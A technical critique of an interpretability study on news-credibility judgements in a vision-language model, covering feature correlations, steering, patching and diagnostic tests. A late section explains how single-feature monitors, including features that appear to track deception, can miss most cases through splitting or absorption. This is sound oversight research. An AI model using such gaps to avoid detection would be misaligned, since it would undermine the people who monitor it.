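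Their claim about features is based on individual features. The leading positive feature responds to The New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and its activation has a correlation of +0.745 with the readout. The leading negative feature responds to the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror, and its activation has a correlation of −0.844.

With only eight outlets, a feature can reach such correlations without grading credibility. The table shows how some made-up features would correlate with the outlets' average readouts. Each feature is equally active on the outlets listed for it and inactive on the others.

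| Made-up feature responds to | Correlation with the readout |
|---|---|
| National Enquirer only | −0.75 |
| Enquirer, Sun and Mirror | −0.82 |
| All four tabloids | −0.85 |
| New York Times, Reuters and BBC | +0.71 |

The real features could therefore be detectors for a few names. A feature for the tabloid page layout would also do well, although it would have to respond to the Daily Mail too. A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by measuring the features' activations on outlets not used to choose them. InfoWars, for example, should activate a feature for low credibility but not a detector for three tabloid names.

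Liao and Cao repeated the training with five random seeds. The strongest correlation in each run had an absolute value of at least 0.74, with an average of 0.81, and the outlets at one extreme were reputable while those at the other were disreputable. The features therefore do not depend on one particular training run. But every search used the same outlets, so a feature that detects a few outlet names could recur just as reliably.

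A larger dictionary also makes a match more likely. Korznikov and colleagues fixed an autoencoder's feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. They then chose the best feature for recognising a concept, such as sentiment or a news topic. It classified texts with 70% accuracy, the same as the best feature in a fully trained autoencoder. Guessing would give 50%. Running the credibility search on a dictionary with random directions would show how much of the 0.81 comes from having so many features to choose from.

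### What the steering measured

In the steering test, Liao and Cao added the negative feature's direction to the layer-20 vector for The New York Times and the positive feature's direction to the vector for the Enquirer. The table gives the readout at each strength α.

| Strength α | New York Times, negative direction added | Enquirer, positive direction added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.25 | −4.81 |
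| 4 | +6.12 | −4.75 |
| 8 | +5.94 | −4.62 |
| 16 | +5.56 | −4.50 |
| 32 | +4.81 | −4.25 |
| 64 | +2.62 | −3.19 |

At a strength of 64, the readout moved by −3.63 for the Times and +1.62 for the Enquirer. The gap between the two outlets is about 11, and neither answer changed sign. Still, every increase in strength moved the readout the expected way, so the two directions do affect the answer.

How much a feature contributes on real pages also depends on how much its activation differs between them:

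contribution ≈ (difference in activation) × (effect per unit of activation)

Steering measures only the effect per unit of activation. If the negative feature's activation were 8 higher for the Enquirer than for the Times, the table suggests that the feature would account for about 0.3 units of the gap, or 3%. If the activation were 64 higher, the feature would account for about 3.6 units, or a third. These estimates assume that α and the activation have the same units. Liao and Cao don't report the natural activations, so their results don't show whether the feature is major or minor.

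Ablation would test more directly whether the model relies on the negative feature. If it does, setting the feature to zero on an Enquirer page should raise the readout. Liao and Cao report no such test.

A vector can steer a model well without resembling anything the model does by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put words into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. They compared the steering vectors with the natural difference in activations between prompts whose examples demonstrated the task and prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference. Shortened to that length, they had almost no effect. In the Qwen model, a vector built for a different task worked slightly better than the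 past-tense vector when stretched to the same length.

Liao and Cao's case is more favourable in one respect, because copying the natural layer-20 vector from one masthead's page to another gave a transfer of 0.54, so later layers evidently use information about the outlet that is present at layer 20. The equivalent patch did almost nothing in Shih and colleagues' two models. Comparing Liao and Cao's two features with other directions of the same length would help to show whether the features hold much of that information.

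Many directions can have the same effect. To a first approximation, steering along a direction d changes the readout by α(g·d), where g is the gradient of the readout with respect to the layer-20 vector. Since only g·d has to stay the same, d can vary in 3,583 of the 3,584 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about steering vectors in general.

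They also report that vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, even for one pair pointing more than 120 degrees apart. This experiment is less convincing than the argument, since two such different vectors may have had similar effects only because both effects were small.

Liao and Cao infer from the larger shift for the Times that the model represents low credibility more robustly than high credibility. But the two tests used different features as well as different outlets. Adding and subtracting the same direction on both pages would separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the outlet.

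### Steering the override

In their steering experiment, Liao and Cao used the same negative direction to cut the higher-rated outlets' advantage by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. On badly sourced articles, the average readout for these outlets fell from +1.58 to −0.76. At a steering strength of 96, the advantage was only 0.23.

Liao and Cao call the intervention selective because the score for the lower-rated outlets stayed at −4.21, but that score could not have changed, since they did not steer those pages. Subtracting 2.35 by hand from every score for a higher-rated outlet would also cut the advantage by 41%. Steering can therefore reduce the outlet's advantage, but this result doesn't show where the advantage comes from.

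The same direction lowered the scores of reputable outlets that Liao and Cao had not used to select it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera. The effect per unit of steering strength was about 60% as large as for the original outlets. The direction therefore has a fairly general effect on the answer, but this doesn't show that the feature responds to these outlets, because steering adds the direction whether or not the feature is active.

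### How both claims can be true

Liao and Cao state that interpretable features carry the model's credibility judgement. They also state that they could not trace the override to features. These claims are compatible because they concern different things. A feature tracks reputation if its activation rises or falls with the outlet's standing. The override is a comparison between two effects: changing the outlet moves the readout by nearly six units, while changing the sourcing moves it by just over three. To explain the override, a researcher would have to find the features that produce each effect and show why the outlet's total effect is larger.

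Suppose sixty features follow reputation perfectly, and each adds 0.1 to the readout for a reputable outlet. All sixty would have a correlation of 1 with the outlet's effect, and a strong enough push along any of them could change the answer. A search for features that track reputation would quickly find them, but a search for the features that produce most of the effect would find that each contributes only a sixtieth of it.

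The features that best track a property may also not be the ones that drive the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in a similar set-up, using an autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and measuring the output as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The researchers ranked the features by how closely their directions matched a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the logit difference was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

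Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features on both lists then changed 12% of the answers, and those ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The probe's ranking therefore picked out features that had some effect, but it was a poor guide to the ones that mattered most.

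Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect patterns in the input from features that push the output towards particular words. Few features do both well, and discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Liao and Cao cite this work for their steering method, but the top features they report are those with the strongest correlations. Ranking features by their measured effects might have selected different ones.

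### Inconclusive is not negative

Liao and Cao's search leaves open whether a few features dominate the override. To establish that none do, which would be a negative result, they would have to decide what counts as dominant, measure each candidate's effect, and show that their method finds a dominant feature when one exists. They don't report any of this, or how they carried out the search.

The study's explanation that credibility is distributed goes further than its inconclusive result allows. It is a hypothesis about why the search failed, because the study did not measure the features' contributions. Measuring them and finding them spread over many features would have given a conclusive answer for that dictionary.

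*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a stricter search. The researchers choose candidate features on one part of the data, check them on another, and compare each with control features that are active about as often. A feature counts as causal only if its effect is large, exceeds the effects of the controls and is specific to the concept. In the credibility study, a feature for the outlet's influence should have a large effect when the masthead changes and little effect when only the sourcing changes.

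### Measuring how concentrated an effect is

A single number can show whether a few features dominate. Let c be the change in the readout from patching one feature alone. The effective number of features is

N = (Σ|c|)² / Σc²

with both sums running over all the features. N is 1 if a single feature has the whole effect, and it equals the number of features if they all contribute equally. This is a version of the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces back to work by Bell and Dean in 1970. Neuroscientists use the same idea to count dimensions. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) gives the example of a ten-dimensional signal with 95% of its variance in two dimensions, which one might describe as effectively two-dimensional.

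The total effect in each row of the table is 6 units of log-odds.

| Contributions | N | Features needed for 90% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 | 36 / 17.5 = 2.1 | 3 |
| Sixty of 0.1 | 36 / 0.6 = 60 | 54 |
| One of 3 and thirty of 0.1 | 36 / 9.3 = 3.9 | 25 |

In the last row, N is only about 4, although half of the effect comes from thirty small features. The number of features needed for 90% of the effect is therefore also worth reporting.

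*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives feature counts for an ordinary model and one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The ordinary model needed 343 features for the task of choosing between two names and 90 for the greater-than task, while the adversarially trained model needed 276 and 63. Even well-studied behaviours can involve dozens or hundreds of features, so a count of sixty for credibility would not be unusual.

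Like the influence scores of an attribution graph, N ignores signs. Features can also interact, so their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Patching all of them together would reveal both problems. The result also depends on how features are selected. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), five features clearly dominate, but partly because the method penalises using additional features.

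Liao and Cao report no such figure, although they could get it by patching the features one at a time, which would take little compute. Two pages can differ in at most 64 active features, so N cannot exceed 64 for any pair. Calculating N once for a change of masthead and once for a change of sourcing would show whether either effect depends on a few features.

### Does the failed search rule out a graph?

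Liao and Cao give the inconclusive search as their reason for using patching rather than a transcoder attribution graph. This reasoning is partly convincing, because autoencoders and transcoders are both sparse dictionaries. If one divides the credibility signal among many features, the other may do the same. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* often contained many near-duplicate visual features, so a graph of the newspaper page might also show the masthead's influence spread across many features.

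But transcoders might succeed even though an autoencoder at one site failed. Liao and Cao's autoencoder decomposes the vector at one layer and position, while transcoders decompose the computation of every MLP at every position. An attribution graph might show a handful of features that recognise the outlet at the masthead's image tokens, even if their influence is spread over many features at the last position.

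The opposite can also happen, where a model stores a variable compactly but spreads its effect across many components. Shih and colleagues trained models to keep track of a hidden two-valued state, and could redirect the next step by editing one or two directions in a vector. In one version of the task, removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the edit's effect. In another, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect. How compactly a model stores a variable therefore doesn't determine how many components use it.

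The resources needed to train transcoders would have been a better reason for not building an attribution graph. Patching was a sensible way to find the layers where the judgement takes effect, but it could not complete the feature search. A whole-vector patch replaces all the features at once, so it would give the same transfer whether one feature carried the signal or sixty shared it.

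## Explanations for a scattered signal, and the test for each

If patching shows that sixty features share the masthead's influence, the reason is still unclear. The model may combine many small cues, or the dictionary may have split a single direction in the model into many features. Searching at the wrong layer or with too few newspapers can give the same result.

### Patch features in groups

Most of the tests use two curves, which rank the features by their measured effects on half of the articles and keep the other half for testing. The restoration curve shows the transfer when the donor's value of the top feature is copied into the recipient's run, then the values of the top two, then the top three, and so on. The removal curve shows what share of the gap between the outlets disappears when the recipient's values for the same sets of features are copied into the donor's run. Arora and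 colleagues drew similar curves for neuron circuits of many sizes.

A random ordering of the same features shows how much the ranking contributes. If all the features had equal effects that add up, both orderings would give the same straight line. If a few features dominated, the ranked curve would rise much faster at first than the random one. In the credibility study's dictionary, two pages can differ in at most 64 active features, so both ranked curves for six articles take no more than 768 runs, or about an hour at five seconds per run.

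The end of the restoration curve should be compared with the transfer of the whole vector, not with 1. At layer 20, the whole vector gave 0.54 for the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer. If the curve ended near 0.5, the features would account for nearly all of the vector's effect. If it ended at 0.1, most of the effect would depend on the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

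### Single features and groups in Circuit-Diff

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for the features that carry a fact and compared single features with groups. They edited one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B using MEMIT, a method that makes small changes to the weights of several MLP layers. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after each edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder, and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

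Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited models' graphs counted as having appeared, and 27% of those in the original graphs counted as having disappeared. These were far too many, so Friedman and Song filtered them using a null, a measure of how much features change when the answer should stay the same. They took the null from prompts about other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer, such as other places in Paris for the Eiffel Tower. They kept only the features that changed by more than the 99th percentile of the changes on those prompts, which left 14% of the features in the edited graphs and 3% of those in the original ones.

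The prompts in this null are unrelated to the edited subject, but features for Paris are likely to be active on them too, so the filter removes side effects that random text might not reveal. It can't remove features that respond to editing the Eiffel Tower, whatever the new answer is. Friedman and Song found a few features with no clear meaning that recurred in about a dozen of 25 edits, and they advise discounting them. A credibility study could build a similar null using pages with different articles from the same outlet.

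Friedman and Song then patched the selected features in the unedited model. Patching a single feature rarely changed the answer much. For 24 edits, they also patched the top 5% of the features together and compared the effect with that of patching an equal number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph. The table gives the change in the centred logit, which is the answer's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

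| Patch | Selected features | Same number, ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the new answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Insert the new answer, after the filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, after the filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The selected features did better at inserting an answer. They had no clear advantage at suppressing one, and did worse at it after the filter. In a separate comparison on 12 edits without the filter, they did better in 9 to 11 of the insertion tests, depending on group size. A result of 9 out of 12 is weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads at least that often in about 7% of attempts.

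The reported effect sizes are also upper limits, because Friedman and Song multiplied activations by up to 8 and reported each group at its best strength and range of layers. A fall of 42 logits suggests that the activations were well outside their natural range.

If changing single features has little effect but changing a group has a large one, the small effects may add up, or the other features may compensate when only one is changed. Comparing the group's effect with the sum of the separate effects would distinguish these explanations.

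### The model adds up many small cues

"Distributed" most naturally means that the model combines many small pieces of evidence. A newspaper's name might activate features for its owners, its readers and its most famous stories, with each feature moving the answer slightly.

The Eiffel Tower edit gives this picture some support. The features that appeared with Rome included one each for Caesar and his legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. Those that disappeared with Paris included features for the French Revolution and French ports. The model seems to store a place as a set of associations. But these features come from a ranked list for one edit, and the list doesn't show how much each association contributes to the answer.

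In the newspaper judgement, the model can also use more than one source of information about the outlet, because a real news page shows its logo, name and web address. Liao and Cao found that the BBC's logo alone gave a readout of +5.92 and its name alone +3.91, while the National Enquirer's logo gave −1.08 and its name −4.59. A web address with no masthead or logo also outweighed the quality of the article.

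A simpler version of this explanation is that the model has one feature per outlet. A few features would then dominate the comparison between any two outlets, but those features would differ from pair to pair. Someone looking for features that explain all eight outlets would find none that dominate.

The first step in testing this version is to calculate the effective number of features for each pair separately. If it is small for every pair, and the leading features for Reuters and The Sun differ from those for the Mail and the Enquirer, the features represent outlets. If the number is large even for one pair, the next step is to change one cue at a time, for example by removing the logo and leaving the web address. The explanation holds if each cue has its own group of features and the groups' separate effects add up to their joint effect. The result should also hold after retraining the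 dictionary, since a dictionary can split a single cue into many features.

### The dictionary divided or hid a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this happens in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They used the name task, where one property that matters is whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence.

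The first features were built by hand. Each was the average activation over all prompts with one value of the property, minus the overall average. Swapping one of these features for the other gave the same answer as a full patch more than 80% of the time. The model therefore represents the property in a form that a single swap can change.

Their sparse autoencoders nevertheless split it into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts, the groups hardly overlapped, and the features had no clear meaning. With autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, editing a few features could change the property. With autoencoders trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more edits to have a detectable effect on any of the properties tested.

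The training objective can cause this over-splitting by itself. Makelov and colleagues constructed artificial activations from two round clusters of points, which two features would describe ideally. A dictionary of many random features got a lower training loss than the ideal pair. Shi and colleagues report that the construction used 100 dimensions and 1,000 random features. The loss stayed lower for every sparsity penalty up to about 7, so more data would not have fixed the problem.

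Newer autoencoders may be less prone to it. In the conference version, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), some types trained on the task's own prompts could edit these properties about as well as the handmade features. Liao and Cao used one of these types.

Occlusion is a different failure, in which a strong concept keeps the dictionary from learning a weaker one. One attention head in the name task uses both names, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The autoencoders learned features for many of the names that the model should output, but for few of the repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for the output names before training, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated names. In the newspaper study,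 the article's topic might occlude the outlet, or the outlet might occlude the sourcing.

The third failure is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described and Shi and colleagues review. Suppose the model writes one direction for tabloids and another, perpendicular to it, for the National Enquirer, both with length 1. If a dictionary has a feature for each direction, both are active on an Enquirer page and the sparsity penalty is 2. A single Enquirer feature that writes both directions could give the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1, or 1.4 if every feature's direction must have length 1. A dictionary that limits the number of active features also benefits, because it can use the freed place for another feature. The general tabloid feature then doesn't activate on Enquirer pages, even though the Enquirer is an obvious example of a tabloid.

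Chanin and colleagues found a case of feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for that word activated instead. Ablating the word's feature lowered the margin for the correct letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other feature changed it by no more than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%. That rate depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only this spelling task.

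The main test for splitting compares the top features with a single fitted direction. The researcher fits the direction on some outlets and patches it on others. If the direction restored 0.45 of the gap at layer 20, but no single feature restored more than 0.05 and thirty features were needed to reach 0.45, the dictionary would have split up a direction that the model uses as a single unit. As with any single direction, the researcher also has to rule out a dormant pathway.

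To test for occlusion, researchers can subtract the stronger concept from the activations, train again, and check whether features for the weaker one appear. To test for absorption, they can find pages where a general feature is unexpectedly inactive and ablate the specific features there. They can then remove the general direction from those features' outputs and ablate them again. If only the first ablation has an effect, the specific features had absorbed the general concept.

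### Retrain with other widths and seeds

Retraining the dictionary at a different size helps because the model stays the same. Wider dictionaries tend to split concepts and narrower ones tend to merge them. If doubling the number of features in the dictionary also doubles the number needed for most of the effect, while the fitted direction works as well as before, the count reflects the dictionary's size. A count that stays about the same is better evidence that the model uses that many components.

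Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed tests whether individual features are reproducible, and the evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues report one comparison in which 94% of the features in a GPT-2 dictionary closely matched the direction of a feature in a second dictionary trained from another seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studied several models, layers and types of autoencoder, and found that the features that recur between seeds carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features each have little effect alone, but they tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, which suggests that the dictionary divides a shared region along different axes each time.

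A researcher would expect to see many weak features in such a region. They can test this by patching, for each seed, the whole subspace spanned by that seed's leading features. If the features differ between seeds but their subspaces overlap and give about the same transfer, the subspace is a better unit of explanation than any feature in it. Patching a random subspace with the same number of dimensions should give much less transfer.

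Features with similar directions can still affect a model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features by direction across dictionaries trained with different seeds, then ablated them in the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the two features' effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

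Two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. At the layer where the features act, Li measures the mismatch as

squared error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ the similarity of their activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions, equal strengths and ρ = 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, above the limit of 0.25. Applying this limit at the edited layer mispredicted the result for no more than 1.3% of pairs in the first test, so it works as a cheap screen.

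Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out splitting, because an objective that rewards splitting can reward similar splits every time. The position features in GPT-2 Small, for example, resembled each other across seeds and training sets more than chance would explain.

### The signal is in the reconstruction error

An autoencoder minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, so it tends to learn directions along which activations vary a lot, which may not be the ones that affect the answer. Suppose the vectors for two pages differ by a length of 10, and the part of that difference that determines credibility has a length of 1. That part makes up 1% of the squared difference. The credibility study's autoencoder leaves 2.5% of variance unexplained, so its dictionary could miss that part completely and still look accurate.

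Research on other models shows that variance and effect can differ this much. In an experiment on concept vectors that Shi and colleagues describe, a component that typically contained 6 to 7% of the variance had most of the effect. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping all the rest did so in 5%. In another study, a dictionary used 593 features to represent a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token.

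A linear function of the activation can predict part of a real dictionary's error, with an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the dictionary, so these errors are not just noise either. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted their feature circuits.

The problem may be worse when activations differ from the transcoder's training data. After Friedman and Song edited facts in a model, the graphs' replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. Friedman and Song infer that error nodes had absorbed what the transcoder, trained on the unedited model, could not represent.

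The direct test patches the features and the error separately. If ĥ is the reconstruction and e = h − ĥ is the error, the two patches are

features only: h_recipient + (ĥ_donor − ĥ_recipient)

error only: h_recipient + (e_donor − e_recipient)

Patching the features and patching the error add up to a patch of the whole vector. If the error alone gives a transfer of 0.4 out of 0.54 and the features alone give 0.1, most of the signal is in the error. If neither has much effect alone, the effect depends on their combination. Patching in a random vector as long as the error difference should have little effect.

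In the conference version of their study, Makelov and colleagues use a related test that needs no contrast pair. They replace an activation with

average activation + e

so that only the error still contains information about the particular prompt. If the model performs much better than it does with the average alone, the error contains something the task needs. For a credibility study, the next step would be to fit a direction to the errors or to train a dictionary that also has to preserve the model's output.

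### The features back each other up

Features can be redundant, just as whole attention heads can compensate for one another. For example, two features, A and B, might both be 1 for a trusted outlet and 0 for a distrusted one. If the readout is 6 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0, the features could produce it in the three ways shown in the table, which gives effects in log-odds.

| Readout | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A alone |
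|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A + 3B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 × the larger of A and B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 × the smaller of A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, removing both features together has an effect of 6, while the effects of removing each one alone add up to 0. This excess indicates redundancy. In the third row, the separate effects add up to 12, twice the joint effect, because the model needs both features.

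Features in the same layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so any redundancy between them must arise in later layers. For example, a later neuron might reach its full output with only one of the two features present. Small changes to the activations may not reveal this, because they can leave the neuron's output unchanged.

With many redundant features, the removal curve stays nearly flat at first and rises steeply once the remaining features can no longer compensate. The restoration curve rises quickly because a few features are enough. If the effects were additive, the removal curve would be steepest at the start and closely match the restoration curve.

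Ranking the features by single ablations would defeat this test, because redundant features would all come last. Ranking by restoration avoids that. Another option is to remove the leading features first and measure how much the effect of each remaining feature grows. Testing all 2,016 pairs of the 64 features on six articles would take 12,096 runs, or about 17 hours.

### The representation is curved

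A dictionary feature adds a multiple of one fixed direction, but some concepts seem to need at least two directions. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found days of the week and months arranged in circles inside language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane containing the circle reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole layer.

Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Patching the first coordinate alone can turn January into July. But if the donor is April, the same patch gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month. Patching both coordinates works for any pair. A sparse dictionary might describe the circle with twelve features, one for each month, so the effect would look scattered even though two dimensions contain all of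 it.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B by Bhalla and colleagues fit this pattern. The dictionaries kept describing curved concepts better as the researchers allowed more features, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions involved. Individual features often responded to only part of the curve. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit.

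The geometry doesn't show how the model computes with these concepts. GPT-2 Small has clear circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle, so the underlying number of dimensions is still unknown.

Fitting subspaces of one, two and three dimensions to some outlets and patching them on others would test whether the model represents credibility along a curve. If transfer jumps at two or three dimensions and then plateaus, and matching it takes many more features than dimensions, that would support the explanation. Plotting each feature's activation against the outlets' standing should then show some features that are most active in the middle of the scale. Eight outlets are too few for this test, because their average vectors differ in at most seven dimensions, so a seven-dimensional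 subspace would fit them perfectly however the model represented credibility.

### The search looked in the wrong place

In the credibility study, patching the whole vector at layer 20 gave just over half of the full transfer. The rest of the signal reached the last position after layer 20, so no dictionary at this site could have captured it. Features for the outlet may also be easier to find at the masthead's image tokens, before attention moves the information.

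A search at the wrong position can miss the signal completely. In the spelling task, information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onward, and the measure of absorption detects nothing at the word itself. In the Eiffel Tower example, features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the end of the tower's name and in late layers at the final position, so a search at one layer and position would have found only part of the change.

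The choice of units matters even at the right layer. Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits using the activations inside an MLP than using the dimensions of its output. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output's dimensions lack.

The test is to patch whole vectors across layers and positions, then repeat the feature search where the transfer is high. For the newspaper judgement, layer 21 (transfer 0.85) would be a better place to search than layer 20. If a few features dominate there, layer 20 was too early. If every layer, head or position has a small effect when patched alone but a large one when patched with others, the computation itself has several parts.

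A later layer can also give a trivial result. After the final layer, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits depends on a single direction, apart from normalisation, because the model computes each logit from a fixed vector. A dominant feature near the end may therefore represent only the answer. To count as a credibility feature, it should respond less when the model says "Yes" to an unrelated question.

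### There were too few examples, or the ranking was poor

With only eight outlets, unrelated features often correlate strongly with the readout. If their averages for the outlets were independent and normally distributed, about 36 of every 1,000 would reach +0.74 or −0.74 by chance, and 9 would reach +0.84 or −0.84. Using more articles wouldn't change these numbers, because it makes each average more precise but doesn't add outlets. A list of the best correlations may therefore contain many features unrelated to credibility, and patching them will have small effects.

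Random error can also make a signal look scattered when the researcher measures effects directly. Suppose one feature accounts for all 6 units of a gap, and measurement error gives each of 63 irrelevant features an apparent effect of 0.1 units in either direction. If the researcher ignores the signs, the irrelevant features seem to contribute 6.3 units in total, more than the one that matters. Averaging the signed effects over many articles reduces this error.

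Ranking features by correlation also ignores the size of their activations. A feature whose activation rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in step with the readout has a perfect correlation but probably a negligible effect. Ranking by activation is not a safe alternative, because the features with the highest activation did no better than random ones when Friedman and Song patched features one at a time.

A feature's direction can also be misleading. In a synthetic experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 features of a dictionary pointed almost exactly the same way as the known features they were meant to represent, but two of them never activated when their known feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, as many as 17 failed this way.

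The test for this explanation is to rank the features by patching and repeat the search with 8, 16 and 32 outlets. If a few features stand out more as the number of outlets grows, and the same ones rank highest in separate halves of the data, then poor data or a poor ranking caused the scatter. If the two halves have no top features in common even with more outlets, the study is too small to identify which features matter, though it may still be large enough to measure the effect of patching all of them together.

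### Monitoring and editing with single features

A monitor that tracks one feature can fail even when the feature's description is right. If the dictionary has split a concept into ten features, each active on a different tenth of the cases, a monitor on one of them misses 90% of the cases. Absorption may be worse, because the general feature can be inactive on the clearest examples of the concept. Redundancy does less harm, since any one of the redundant features can trigger the monitor.

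A fitted direction usually detects a concept better than a dictionary feature does, provided you can name the concept in advance. In a comparison on 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues review, five supervised methods with small training sets did better than autoencoder features. Simple classifiers also did better on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or came from a different source than the training data. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seem to respond to deception and to vulnerabilities in code, but they reported selected successes and did not measure how many cases a monitor would catch.

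Redundancy causes the opposite problem for editing. Removing one feature may change nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. If the signal has many parts, removing one leaves most of the behaviour in place. Changing enough features to control the answer can amount to replacing most of the vector, as Makelov and colleagues found with autoencoders trained on general text. That risks damaging everything else the vector contains.

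Anyone who retrains the dictionary also has to retest the monitor or the edit. Li's results come from vision models, but they show that a feature with nearly the same direction may not have the same function.

### Which explanation fits

The table lists the tests in a sensible order. The first two problems can invalidate all the later results, so they are worth ruling out before retraining anything. The explanation that the judgement depends on many small cues comes last because most of the other explanations can account for the same results.

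| Explanation | Test | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples or a poor ranking | Add outlets and rank by measured effect | A few features pull ahead, and the same ones lead in both halves of the data |
| Wrong layer or position | Repeat the search where the whole vector has a high transfer | A few features dominate there, and they don't just represent "Yes" |
| Computation spread over layers or heads | Patch them separately and together | Small separate effects and a large joint effect |
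| Signal in the error | Patch the features and the error separately | The error gives most of the transfer, and a random vector of the same length doesn't |
| Redundant features | Compare joint removal with the sum of single removals | The joint effect is much larger, and the removal curve starts flat |
| Splitting | Fit one direction and retrain at other widths | One direction matches many features, and their number grows with width |
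| Occlusion | Subtract the stronger concept and retrain | Features for the weaker concept appear |
| Absorption | Ablate specific features where the general one is silent | The effect disappears once they no longer write the general direction |
| Curved representation | Fit one, two and three dimensions | The transfer jumps at two or three, then levels off |
| Many small cues | Change one cue at a time and retrain | Each cue has its own features, their effects add up, and their number stays stable |

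Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model might combine a name and a logo while the dictionary splits each into ten features.

### Reporting an inconclusive search

A short report can give readers enough to judge which explanations remain. The letters stand for values to fill in.

1. The search covered F features of a dictionary trained on data D. It took place at layer L and position P, where patching the whole vector gives a transfer of T.
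2. It used M outlets and A articles, and ranked the features by measure R. The tests used outlets or articles that played no part in the ranking.
3. The strongest feature gives a transfer of t₁, the ten strongest together give t₁₀, and ten random features give t₀. All the features together give t_F, and the error alone gives t_E.
4. Removing the top K features together has J times the summed effect of removing them one at a time.
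5. One direction fitted to other outlets gives a transfer of t_D. With W other widths and S other seeds, the number of features needed for 90% of the features' joint effect ranges from N₁ to N₂.
6. In a control where one feature dominates by construction, the same search finds it in C out of 100 attempts.
7. These results rule out explanations X and leave explanations Y open.
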